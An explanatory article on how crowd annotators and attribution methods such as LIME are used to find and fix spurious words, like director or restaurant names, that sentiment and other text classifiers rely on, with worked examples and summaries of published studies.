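# Using Crowd Annotators to Find and Fix the Spurious Words a Text Classifier Relies On

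## What makes a word spurious, and how a model's reliance on it is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text. A sentiment classifier, for example, typically labels reviews or short posts as positive or negative, and in some systems neutral. Developers usually train a classifier on texts that people have already labelled, adjusting it until its predictions match those labels as closely as possible. The classifier can come to rely on anything in the texts that improves the match, including words with no bearing on whether the writer liked the film or the meal, such as the name of a director or a restaurant chain. Researchers call these spurious words. One way to find them is to ask crowd annotators, people who do small paid tasks online, which words a classifier should and should not use.

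### How a name can flip a prediction

The simplest kind of sentiment classifier ignores word order and keeps one number per word, its weight. To classify a review, the model multiplies each word's weight by the number of times the word occurs, adds the results into a score *s*, and turns the score into a probability with the logistic function:

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and the model labels anything above that as positive. Suppose that training has produced a weight of +1.2 for "enjoyable", −1.5 for "boring" and +1.8 for "spielberg", and that every other word has a weight of zero. (These numbers are made up.)

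| Review | Score | p(positive) | Predicted label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An enjoyable film | 1.2 | 0.77 | positive |
| A boring film | −1.5 | 0.18 | negative |
| A boring film from Spielberg | 0.3 | 0.57 | positive |
| An enjoyable film from Spielberg | 3.0 | 0.95 | positive |

The third prediction is wrong because the director's name outweighs the only word in the sentence that expresses an opinion. Training still worked in the usual sense. If most of the training reviews that mention Spielberg are favourable, a positive weight on his name reduces the training error, and the training procedure has no other information about what the name means.

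Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, found similar weights when they fitted a classifier of this kind to sentences from movie reviews. The words with large positive weights included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". The words with negative weights included "boring" and "failure", but also "seagal", after Steven Seagal, an actor known for martial-arts films. The weight on "seagal" was larger in magnitude than the weight on "failure".

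### Spurious and genuine words

Wang and Culotta chose a definition simple enough for annotators to apply. They call the relationship between a word and a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label, and spurious otherwise. They acknowledge that this reduces a long debate about causality to a yes-or-no decision, which they leave to people. Two annotators judged each word and agreed 96% of the time, and most disagreements involved slang and abbreviations. The definition is therefore workable, at least for words that already stand out.

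Spurious words turned out to be common among the strongly weighted ones. In the movie reviews, the annotators' labels came to 90 spurious words and 174 genuine ones. In a set of Kindle book reviews the spurious words were in the majority, 119 against 100. (Wang and Culotta went on to train a second classifier to detect such words automatically.)

A yes-or-no decision about whether a word is spurious hides an important difference in why words correlate with labels. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare "Titanic" and "not" in movie reviews, both of which may correlate with a sentiment label. "Titanic" doesn't affect the sentiment, but it shares a common cause with the positive label in how the data came about. For instance, a search engine may return mostly favourable reviews for famous films. "Not" does affect the sentiment, since it can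 turn praise into criticism, but its effect depends on the words around it. A word can also have both kinds of link, as when "not" changes the meaning of a sentence and is also over-represented in negative reviews.

Joshi and colleagues define this distinction precisely using two quantities from the theory of causation. Both concern the correct label, the one a competent reader would give.

- The *probability of necessity* starts from a text that contains the word and has the label. Replace the word with a random alternative that fits the context. The quantity is the probability that the label changes.
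- The *probability of sufficiency* starts from a text that lacks the word and has a different label. Put the word in. The quantity is the probability that the text now has the label in question.

"Titanic" has necessity and sufficiency close to zero. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, because removing it from "not good" reverses the label, but adding it to an arbitrary review doesn't guarantee a particular label. Both quantities depend on the text, and even "Titanic" matters in a sentence like "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", so describing a word in general requires averaging over many texts.

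Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, which makes "not" highly spurious. They concede that on a strict reading almost every word would qualify, because context can modify nearly anything. A narrower definition is more useful for work with annotators: a spurious word correlates with a label without giving a reason for it. By this definition "Titanic" is spurious and "not" is genuine, though a model can still misuse it. Deleting "Titanic" from a classifier's vocabulary removes a distraction, but without "not" the classifier cannot tell "good" from "not good".

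### Three ways to estimate reliance

Language and data determine whether a word is spurious, but a correlation in the training data does not show that a given model uses the word. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the paper's training data, the odds of a contradiction were about ten times higher when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". Yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa, the two language models trained on that data, met the paper's criterion for using the pattern.

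They also tested 13 word-based features in two sentiment datasets and found that BERT exploited none of them. This is limited evidence about names like Spielberg's because the features were, by their own account, largely sentiment words. Their edits also removed a feature while keeping the meaning of the text, so a good classifier should not have changed its prediction.

A model's *reliance* on a word is how much its prediction changes because the word is present. Explanation methods estimate reliance by giving each word a number, called an attribution.

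**Linear weights.** In a linear model like the one in the table, a word's weight measures how much the model relies on it. The weight of +1.8 on "spielberg" means that each occurrence of the name multiplies the odds of a positive prediction by about six (e^1.8), whatever else the review contains. The same weight applies to every review, and reading it takes no extra computation. Neural networks have no single weight per word, because they pass words through many layers in which the words interact.

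**Word removal** works on any model that outputs probabilities. Researchers run the classifier on a text with and without the word and compare the results. In the made-up model, removing "spielberg" lowers the probability of a positive label by 0.39 in the boring film's review but by only 0.18 in the enjoyable film's review, because the model was already almost certain that the second review was positive. Since the effect varies from text to text, researchers average it over many texts.

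Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured how the log-likelihood of the correct label changed when a word was erased from the input to neural sentiment models. Some words had negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. One was "skip", in a sentence that urged readers to skip work and see the film. "Skip" is generally a reasonable sign of a bad review, so a word that hurts the prediction for one text isn't necessarily spurious.

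Liu, Guo and Mahmud (2021), in *When and Why does a Model Fail?*, used a version that yields a ranked list for people to check. For each text *d* that contains word *j*, they masked the word and computed the absolute change in the probability of each class *k*:

|P(k | d without j) − P(k | d)|

They averaged this over all the texts containing the word. The class with the largest average change became the word's direction, and the size of that change became its importance. Because the absolute value discards the sign of the change, a word that strongly suppresses the positive class can get the same number as a word that strongly supports it.

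Removing a word has a further weakness. The resulting sentence may be ungrammatical or unlike anything in the training data, and the model may respond to that oddity as well as to the loss of the word. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat this as one example of a general rule that every attribution method makes assumptions.

**A local linear approximation.** The best-known method of this type is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* The idea is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost linearly around a single text. For a given review, LIME works as follows:

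1. Make many variants of the review by deleting random sets of its words.
2. Run the classifier on every variant and record the probability it gives.
3. Give each variant an importance that shrinks as it becomes less similar to the original.
4. Choose a small number of words and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which of those words are present.

LIME fits *g* by minimising the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over the variants *z*, where *f* is the classifier, *g* is the linear model and π is the similarity weighting. The coefficients of *g* are the attributions. Because the variants lack different combinations of words, LIME uses far more evidence than removing a single word would provide. To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any one text, so they knew which words LIME should find. It recovered more than 90%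 of them on average. These classifiers were simple, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

Liu and colleagues' sentiment model labelled the sentence "Panera gives me diarrhea" as positive. LIME attributed +0.576 to "panera", an American restaurant chain, and −0.159 to "diarrhea". For "Panera is good", which the model also labelled positive, "panera" received 0.153 and "good" 0.152. The second prediction is correct, so someone who saw only the label would not notice that half of the support for it came from the restaurant's name.

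Two other scores are common in this literature. A gradient score is the derivative of the model's output with respect to the numbers that represent a word, so it measures how quickly the output changes when those numbers change very slightly. An attention score is the weight that a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, puts on one word while processing another. It is a doubtful measure of reliance because, as Sarpong and Commey explain, different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction.

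### Why ordinary test accuracy misses the problem

Developers normally set aside a random part of their labelled data and measure accuracy on it, but that part contains the same coincidences as the rest. If 90 of every 100 reviews that mention Spielberg are favourable in the training data, roughly 90 of every 100 will be favourable in the test data too, so a model that relies on the name gains accuracy. Its mistakes fall on the remaining ten. Wang and Culotta call such texts the minority group, which includes negative sentences that contain "spielberg" and positive ones that contain "seagal". Accuracy on this group shows whether a model relies on spurious words, but one must already know which words are spurious to assemble it.

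An out-of-domain test, on texts from a different source, does not require that knowledge. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a topic classifier to separate newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The word "Posting", which has no connection with either subject, occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers trained a second version on data with many such words removed by hand, then tested both versions on web pages about the two subjects.

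| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little that carried over. Anyone choosing by ordinary test accuracy would still have picked it. The pattern persists in newer systems. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a detector of malicious prompts scored 0.997 out of 1 on held-out data but 0.912 on datasets excluded entirely from training.

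A drop in performance on new data is a warning, but it doesn't establish the cause. The cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 points on the web pages, perhaps because some spurious words remained or because web pages use different vocabulary. Results can also depend heavily on the choice of test. Joshi and colleagues measured whether RoBERTa wrongly assumes that one sentence follows from another when the two share most of their words. On sentence pairs where that assumption fails, accuracy was 56.2% in a purpose-built test set and 93.6% in pairs drawn from the same collection as the training data. The purpose-built pairs also required understanding grammar that was rare in training, such as the passive voice, so the lower figure reflects both reliance on shared words and difficulty with unfamiliar grammar.

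### From marked words to a changed model

Test scores can suggest that something is wrong without identifying the words responsible. Attributions show which words a model uses, but not whether it should use them, which people can judge. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviewed 15 studies that combine model explanations with human judgement. It found a common loop in which researchers show people an explanation of the model, collect their feedback, and use it to update the model, once or over several rounds. Feedback from crowd annotators varies in quality, so it has to be filtered before the model is updated.

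Annotators mark words that should or should not count towards the label. They may see a list of words that influence the model overall, or individual reviews with the influential words highlighted. A list takes far less effort to check, but a review gives the context needed to judge a word like "skip".

The annotators' marks go through two filters. The first is meant to remove marks from people who misread the task or clicked at random. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend precautions such as requiring certain qualifications, asking several people the same question and including a few questions with obvious answers. The second filter checks whether the model relies on the word. Annotators would reject "the" as a reason for a positive label, but if the classifier hardly relies on it, there is nothing to repair. They would accept "boring", which the classifier relies on heavily. "Spielberg"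 is worth acting on because people reject it and the model uses it. A word that passes both filters is called a flagged word, meaning that it may be spurious.

In their survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni distinguish three ways to change the model. Developers can adjust its parameters directly, for example by setting the weight on "spielberg" to zero, which is quick but practical only when the parameters are as easy to read as those of a linear model. They can alter the training data and retrain, either deleting the name from every review or adding unfavourable reviews that contain it. Or they can change the training procedure, for instance by adding a penalty whenever the model gives the name a large attribution. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study comparing these techniques to establish which suits which task or type of model.

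## Scoring annotators' marks for relevance and misalignment

Whether to flag a word depends on two scores, one for its relevance to the label and one for the classifier's reliance on it. The simplest relevance score is the share of annotators who mark the word as a reason for the review's label. If two of three annotators mark "boring" in a review, the word's relevance in that review is 2/3. The reliance score is usually an attribution score. A threshold on each score sorts the words into four groups, according to whether they are relevant and whether the classifier relies on them.

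### Four combinations of relevance and reliance

| | The model relies on the word | The model hardly relies on the word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People call it relevant** | "boring": leave it alone | "dull": the model may be missing evidence, so consider adding training examples that contain it |
| **People call it irrelevant** | "spielberg": a candidate spurious word, to test and perhaps repair | "the": ignore it |

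Only the words in the lower left are flagged. Words in the upper right are harder to interpret, because a low attribution for "dull" isn't always a fault in the model. If the review also contains "boring", that word may be enough for the model to classify the review without "dull".

Smirnova, Yang and Cudre-Mauroux (2024), in *XCrowd*, used nearly the whole table for a different task, relation extraction. Their models decided how a sentence relates two named things, such as whether two people are siblings. Three crowd workers judged each sentence, and those who found the relation highlighted the words that persuaded them. The researchers kept the words that a majority had highlighted and compared them with attributions from LIME and SHAP. SHAP scores a word by its average contribution across different combinations of words.

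They chose a separate attribution threshold for each sentence because a single threshold would leave some sentences with no words above it. For each sentence, they used the threshold that gave the highest F1 score between the model's words and the workers' words. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's words that workers had also marked, and recall, the share of the workers' words that the model used. Choosing thresholds this way also makes the model look as well aligned as its attributions allow. The figures below are for LIME on a set of news sentences with 42 relation types.

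| Model | Precision, correct predictions | Precision, wrong predictions | Recall, correct predictions | Recall, wrong predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PA-LSTM | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| SpanBERT | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Precision fell much further than recall when the models were wrong. Smirnova and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come more from using irrelevant words (the lower left of the table) than from missing relevant ones (the upper right).

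There are two reasons to discount this somewhat. First, they also tried a crude substitute for an attribution, which ignores the model and selects all the words between the two named things. Its precision fell too, from 0.66 on the sentences SpanBERT got right to 0.47 on those it got wrong, so part of the drop comes from sentences cluttered with irrelevant words. Second, the attributions explain whichever relation the model predicted. When that relation is wrong, one would expect the words supporting it to differ from the words people marked for the right one.

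Misalignment helped somewhat in predicting errors on new sentences. A decision tree for detecting SpanBERT's mistakes reached an F1 of 0.47 with information from the attributions and 0.42 without it. A simpler rule raised a warning whenever the words the model relied on did not resemble any that annotators had marked for that relation. It caught 98% of the mistakes, but more than three quarters of its warnings were false.

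Smirnova and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the match between what a model should know and what it does know. Other researchers use different terms, or use the same terms differently. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), "relevance" refers to how relevant users find the words that a system highlights, so it describes the explanation as a whole. *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025) measures alignment in sentiment classification by the overlap between the model's top three words and the annotators' words, and by how similarly the two rank words. Studies of crowd feedback have added other scores, such as an "erroneous score" for each word and a prediction of which words a reader would reject. Relevance and misalignment have no standard formulas, so a figure for either means little unless the reader knows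 how the researchers computed it.

### Overlap between the model's words and people's words

The most transparent measures treat both sides as sets. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, write *S* for the set of words that an attribution method picks out as important to the model, and *G* for the set that people marked. They compute three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- |S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|, the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either set. This is the Jaccard index.
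- |S ∩ G| / |G|, the share of people's words that the model uses, which is the same as recall.
- |S ∩ G| / |S|, the share of the model's words that people accept, which is the same as precision.

Suppose a classifier labels the review "A boring, dull film from Spielberg" as positive. In this invented example, the attributions towards the positive label are +0.30 for "spielberg", −0.25 for "boring", +0.10 for "film", −0.04 for "dull" and zero for the other words. The three largest, ignoring sign, give *S* = {spielberg, boring, film}. Annotators marked *G* = {boring, dull}. The sets share one word, "boring", which is one of the four words in their union, one of the two in *G* and one of the three in *S*, so the scores are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/3. The candidate spurious words are "spielberg" and "film", which are in *S* but not in *G*.

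For finding spurious words, precision is the most useful of the three. The Jaccard index mixes two opposite faults, as two other models for the same review would show:

| Words the model uses | Jaccard index | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| boring | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| boring, dull, film, spielberg | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The model in the upper row misses a relevant word but uses none that people reject, while the model in the lower row uses all the relevant words plus two wrong ones. Sorting reviews by the Jaccard index alone would rank these two cases equally.

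All three scores depend on the rule for turning attributions into a set. Boggust and colleagues tried several rules on images, including taking a fixed number of top features or all those more than one standard deviation above the mean. For text, they added words, starting with those that most strongly supported the prediction, until the model could reach the same prediction with 85% confidence from those words alone. In the Spielberg review, that rule would leave out "boring", which counts against the positive label. Smirnova and colleagues' rule, applied to the absolute values, would set the threshold at 0.04 and include "dull". With the same model, recall would rise from 1/2 to 1.

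Boggust and colleagues combined the scores with whether the prediction was correct, which gave them eight patterns:

| Overlap | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High Jaccard index | human aligned | confuser |
| High precision, low recall | sufficient subset | insufficient subset |
| Low Jaccard index | sufficient context | distractor |
| High recall, low precision | context dependent | context confusion |

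"Sufficient context" is the most interesting pattern here because the prediction is right, so an accuracy score would not reveal the problem. In one example, a model correctly predicted how a beer reviewer rated the aroma, but it relied partly on the word "zilch", which the reviewer had written about the taste. Ratings for taste and aroma tend to go together, so this shortcut often works. In a "distractor" case, the reviewer liked the smell, but the model predicted a low aroma score from "metal", "corn" and "nothing awesome" elsewhere in the review.

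They showed the grouped reviews to a researcher who had helped develop an attribution method and had previously checked its output by skimming a long unsorted file. The researcher quickly noticed that the model sometimes judged a beer's appearance from the single word "beautiful", which is positive but could describe anything about a beer. This was one person in a 45-minute session, so it illustrates how the scores might help but doesn't measure how much.

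In the same session, the researcher found a problem with *G*. In some of the reviews where the model's words and people's words did not overlap at all, the human marks were incomplete or wrong. A missing mark affects the scores in the same way as a spurious word. If the annotators had forgotten to mark "boring", it would have been listed as a candidate along with "spielberg". Marking too much lowers recall instead. The beer annotators had marked whole sentences, including words like "the", so a model could pick out exactly the right adjectives and still get low recall. Removing unreliable annotators reduces some of this noise, but careful annotators also differ in whether they mark a word or a phrase.

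### Correlation, and what the sign adds

Overlap counts a word with a huge attribution the same as a word just above the threshold. Correlation avoids the threshold by comparing the numbers directly. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020) introduced a correlation measure called importance alignment and applied it to natural language inference. The dataset came from people who wrote sentences designed to fool a model. Whenever someone succeeded, they explained in ordinary language why the correct label was correct and why the model might have gone wrong.

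The researchers used three methods to turn an explanation into a score for each input word. The simplest gives a word 1 if it appears in the explanation and 0 otherwise, leaving out common words such as "the". The second takes the scores from another model trained with the explanations as part of its input. For the third, used on 60 examples, three of the researchers judged which words the explanation's writer had in mind, and a word's score was the share of the three who chose it.

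For the model's side they used integrated gradients, a method that moves from a blank input to the actual text in small steps and accumulates each word's effect on the output along the way. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Compute the correlation *r* between the human scores and the absolute values of the attributions for one example.
2. Compute *r* again using an explanation written for a different, randomly chosen example.
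3. Apply the function arctanh to both correlations, which makes them better suited to averaging, and subtract the second from the first.
4. Average the differences over all examples and convert the result back to a correlation with tanh.

The subtraction matters because some agreement is accidental. If a model gives "the" a large attribution everywhere, its attributions will seem to agree with any explanation in which "the" is important.

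BERT-base had the highest alignment, at 0.39 on the 60 examples the researchers judged by hand. The larger transformer models did worse than their base versions. BERT-large scored 0.27, and RoBERTa fell from 0.31 to 0.21 between its base and large versions. Small size alone didn't help, since a model that ignores word order scored only 0.04. The simple word-matching score gave BERT-base 0.21. The word-matching score correlated with the researchers' judgements at only 0.24, so low alignment may partly reflect its failure to capture what people meant.

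Alignment did not predict whether a model avoided a known shortcut, which is a more important result for anyone looking for spurious words. On a test built to measure reliance on shared words, accuracy did not correlate significantly with any of the three versions of alignment. Prasad and colleagues suggest this is because the test concerns general rules, while the explanations concern single examples.

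Another reason may be that the annotators were explaining the model's behaviour. A person who writes "the model probably fell for the director's name" has correctly predicted that behaviour, so the name counts towards high alignment even though the same person would call it irrelevant to the label. Importance alignment measures whether people expect the model to use a word, not whether it should. The measure also covers only examples that the models got wrong, because only those had explanations.

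Prasad and colleagues discarded the sign of the attributions for a similar reason. Attributions are positive for words that pushed the prediction towards the correct label and negative for words that pushed it away. Ideally, the researchers would have matched the positive ones with people's reasons for the label and the negative ones with their reasons for the error, but the explanations mixed the two kinds of reason and the researchers could not separate them.

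Sentiment annotators can often supply the sign, for instance by marking "boring" as a reason for a negative label. Give "boring" and "dull" a human score of −1 and "spielberg" and "film" a score of 0, and compare the made-up classifier above with a faulty copy in which "boring" counts *in favour* of a positive label, at +0.25 instead of −0.25:

| | Jaccard index | Correlation, absolute values | Correlation, signed values |
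| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "boring" at −0.25 | 1/4 | −0.26 | 0.86 |
| "boring" at +0.25 | 1/4 | −0.26 | 0.36 |

Only the signed correlation shows that the copy has the meaning of "boring" backwards. Without the sign, "boring" would be in the upper left of the four-way table, among the words to leave alone.

Even with signed scores, a high correlation doesn't rule out reliance on a spurious word. The original classifier gets 0.86, although it relies most on "spielberg" and mislabels the review. Correlation only reflects whether words with higher human scores also tend to have higher attributions, and the director's name, at 0, has a higher human score than "boring", at −1. Finding spurious words requires checking individual words for large attributions where people expect roughly none.

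The sign also shows which label a spurious word favours, which a developer needs to know to add counterexamples. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) describes restaurant and business reviews from Yelp in which researchers made certain words coincide with particular ratings. In BERT, the planted words had large positive SHAP values for rating label 4 and large negative ones for label 0, which matched the correlation in the training data. The values shrank as the researchers weakened that correlation.

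### When the attribution is wrong

All of these scores assume that the attribution accurately reflects the model, but attribution methods can disagree sharply. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four common methods on one BERT sentiment classifier and one sentence that mentions the actor and director Clint Eastwood. A gradient score ranked "eastwood" highest, LIME and a variant that multiplies the gradient by the input ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. Annotators would presumably reject the name in every case, so whether it was flagged would depend entirely on the method.

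To find out which method is right, one needs a model whose reliance is already known. Bastings and colleagues built such models by planting artificial words in sentiment data and in a set of comments labelled as toxic or not:

1. Copy some of the original texts, insert a new word that occurs nowhere else in the data, and set the label according to that word.
2. Add the altered copies to the original data, making it 20% larger, and train a model on the mixture.
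3. Check that the model gets close to 100% on new texts that contain the planted word, while a model trained only on the original data does no better than chance.
4. Run each attribution method and see where it ranks the planted word.

The check in step 3 succeeded. Models trained on the mixture averaged more than 99.9% accuracy, while the others scored 50%. They also planted harder patterns, in which a word determined the label only when another word was present or only when the words appeared in a certain order. Real classifiers learn such patterns too. For example, BERT models trained on film reviews have learned to rely on phrases like "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the text. An annotator who sees only "3" highlighted would have trouble judging it.

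Bastings and colleagues scored each method by how many planted words it ranked at the top and by how far down the ranking one had to read to find them all. The second score roughly measures an annotator's workload. Some of the most popular methods did poorly even on the simplest pattern, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Small technical choices, such as whether to start from the model's probabilities or the raw scores behind them, could change a method's performance considerably.

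Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, ran an even less ambiguous test. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative. Nothing else in the text could predict the label, and their model reached over 97% accuracy, so it had to be using the articles. Nearly all the attention should have fallen on the articles, but they received only 8.6% of it, while making up 7.9% of the words. A crowd annotator reading the words highlighted by attention would almost certainly have missed the problem.

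They also tested models that select a few words and classify the text from those words alone. These models did very well on the same reviews. But when only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label, the models sometimes also selected the uninformative articles in the other half. Such mistakes produce false candidates, because people would reject these articles while the explanation would wrongly suggest that they matter.

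Planted words are often easier to find than natural ones, because they are conspicuous and predict the label perfectly. A method that misses them is therefore unlikely to find natural ones, and a method that finds them may still miss "spielberg". Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, proposed a more natural test. They removed every negative review containing "movie" from a sentiment dataset and trained BERT on the rest. Its accuracy on test reviews containing that word dropped to 47.5%, about the same as guessing, although the change affected fewer than 3.3% of the reviews. So the classifier could also be wrongly relying on "film", the less suspicious of the two candidates in the Spielberg review. An annotator who read reviews at random would rarely come across such a fault.

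Names can do as much damage with fewer examples. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) tied actors' names to a sentiment in 0.3% of the training reviews. When the name of an actor associated with positive reviews was put into negative ones, accuracy on those reviews fell from 69.9% to 33.4%. Once 1% of the training reviews contained such names, the model misclassified every test review in which the name and the sentiment conflicted.

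In all these tests the researchers knew what they had planted. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined what happens when the person reading the explanation doesn't know. It used images, such as X-rays of hands in which a hospital tag revealed the answer. Attributions highlighted a visible tag when it was present, but they were much less effective for a blurred background. They could also highlight a planted signal in a model that did not rely on it. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanations tested helped people detect the fault unless the researchers had told them what it might be.

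Crowd annotators are in the same situation, except that they judge words, which are separate and readable. A person can judge "spielberg" without knowing in advance that it is the spurious word, which is harder with a blur. The problem of false alarms applies more directly. People will reject an irrelevant word whether or not the model uses it, so their judgement can't correct an error in the attribution.

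Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, developers train one that must rely on a known feature and check that the chosen method highlights it. Developers can also estimate reliance from predictions alone, without attribution, as Ravuru and Srivastava do in their initial screening. For "spielberg", a developer would take the non-positive reviews that mention the name and measure how often the model classifies them as positive. If that rate is significantly higher than the rate for reviews without the name, the word remains suspect. This test requires enough unfavourable reviews of Spielberg's films, which the data may lack.

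## Crowd workers check 2,000 words learned by a sentiment model

The Panera example comes from a study by Liu and colleagues at IBM, who wanted to warn users when a sentiment classifier was probably wrong about a new, unlabelled text. Asking people to check every prediction would take too long, so the researchers asked crowd workers to check the words the classifier had learned. A judgment about a word applies to every text that contains it, including new ones. The researchers left repairing the classifier to future work.

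The classifier was a convolutional neural network, a type of model that detects short patterns of neighbouring words. It classified texts as positive, negative or neutral. Liu and colleagues trained it on about 7.3 million texts, some labelled by people and others labelled automatically based on emoji or hashtags.

### Choosing the 2,000 words

The researchers ranked the words with the masking method from the first section. A word's direction is the label whose probability changes most, on average, when the word is removed. From the words whose direction was positive or negative, they kept the 2,000 with the largest changes. They left out neutral words because users lose the most trust when a system mistakes praise for criticism or the reverse.

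They chose single words over phrases because a single word occurs in more texts, so rejecting one can expose more errors. Also, arbitrary pairs of neighbouring words often mean nothing on their own.

The rule for assigning directions could flag words that the model uses correctly. Suppose that "mediocre" has this effect on one review (the numbers are made up):

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
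| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability with "mediocre" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Probability without it | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Absolute change | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The word "mediocre" makes a positive label less likely, as it should. But the positive label's probability has the largest absolute change, so the published formula gives the word a positive direction, and workers would reject it. This happens in any text where a word lowers the probability of one label and raises the other two, because the three probabilities always add up to 1. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of their words this affected.

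### What the workers judged

The workers came from the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight. They saw a word, a dictionary definition and whether the model had learned to treat the word as positive or negative, then rated how much they agreed on a five-point scale. For "panera", they rated how much they agreed that the name of a restaurant chain is positive. Each page showed five words and included test questions with obvious answers, such as whether "happy" is positive. Five people judged each word, all native English speakers with the platform's highest experience level.

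| | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Judgements collected within one hour | 10,155 |
| Judgements discarded because the worker was untrustworthy | 155 (1.5%) |
| Words judged | 2,000 |
| Words on which at least three workers gave the same answer | 1,725 |
| Words judged to be wrongly learned | 161 |

The model had learned "kashmir", "palestine", "dems", "netflix" and "midterm" as negative, and "panera", "wingstop", "popeyes" and "minister" as positive. Most of these are names, like "spielberg" in the movie reviews. Some words that look wrong may still be informative. For example, students might mention midterms mainly to complain about them, and a worker who sees only the word can't check whether they do.

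The workers accepted the other 1,564 words, or 91% of the words on which a majority agreed. So most of the words that strongly influenced this model were reasonable, even though the model was poor.

Liu and colleagues report 86.25% agreement between workers, meaning that at least three of the five workers agreed on 1,725 of the 2,000 words. The figure doesn't distinguish these narrow majorities from unanimous answers. Even if workers had clicked at random on the five-point scale, with two points counting as agreement, two as disagreement and the middle one as neither, about 63% of the words would have had a majority. The low share of discarded judgements is better evidence that the workers paid attention, although it only shows that they could answer very easy questions.

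### Scoring a single prediction

A prediction isn't necessarily wrong because the text contains a flagged word, as "Panera is good" shows. The researchers therefore computed an *erroneous score*, *e*, for each text, using LIME attributions for that text:

e = (sum of the attributions of the flagged words) / (sum of the attributions of all words that support the predicted label)

The model predicted a positive label for both of their examples:

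| Text | Flagged words | All supporting words | e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panera gives me diarrhea | 0.576 | 0.576 + 0.046 = 0.622 | 0.926 |
| Panera is good | 0.153 | 0.153 + 0.152 = 0.305 | 0.502 |

The 0.046 belongs to "gives", so the restaurant's name supplied 93% of the support for the wrong prediction.

Users choose a threshold and receive a warning when *e* is above it. The score is at most 1 and is negative when the flagged words on balance count against the predicted label. A threshold of 0 therefore produces a warning whenever the flagged words on balance support the prediction.

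The score measures the flagged words' share of the support for a prediction, regardless of the total. If a flagged word contributed only 0.02 and no other word supported the prediction, *e* would be 1. The formula excludes the −0.159 for "diarrhea", although genuine evidence against a prediction is a good reason to doubt it.

Only a threshold between 0.502 and 0.926 would separate the two Panera sentences. The highest threshold in the reported results was 0.4, at which both sentences trigger a warning, even though the model got one of them right. Liu and colleagues used no higher threshold because very few texts in one of their test sets scored above 0.5.

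### How often the warnings were right

That test set consisted of 20,632 tweets from a 2016 competition described in *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (Nakov, Ritter and colleagues, 2019). Only 60 of the 161 flagged words occurred in it, and only 932 tweets contained any of them. For a second test, Liu and colleagues searched Twitter for all 161 words and collected up to 50 recent tweets for each. Removing duplicates and tweets with links left 3,111, and crowd workers supplied the correct labels.

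The table shows precision, the share of warnings for which the classifier's prediction really was wrong.

| | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition tweets | 67.7% | 85.9% |
| Tweets found by searching for flagged words | 70.5% | 90.8% |

At a threshold of 0, the method produced warnings for 455 of the 932 competition tweets and 58% of the tweets in the second set. The 85.9% figure was probably calculated from fewer than 100 tweets, because precision among the 100 highest-scoring tweets was 82%.

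These figures are less impressive given that the classifier's accuracy on the competition tweets was only 0.463. It got 53.7% of them wrong, so warnings attached at random would have been right 53.7% of the time. Compared with that, 67.7% is a modest improvement and 85.9% a substantial one. Labelling every tweet neutral would have been more accurate than the classifier, scoring 0.501. Only four of the 34 teams in Nakov and colleagues' ranking had lower accuracy than the classifier, although Liu and colleagues call it comparable to many of the competition's entries.

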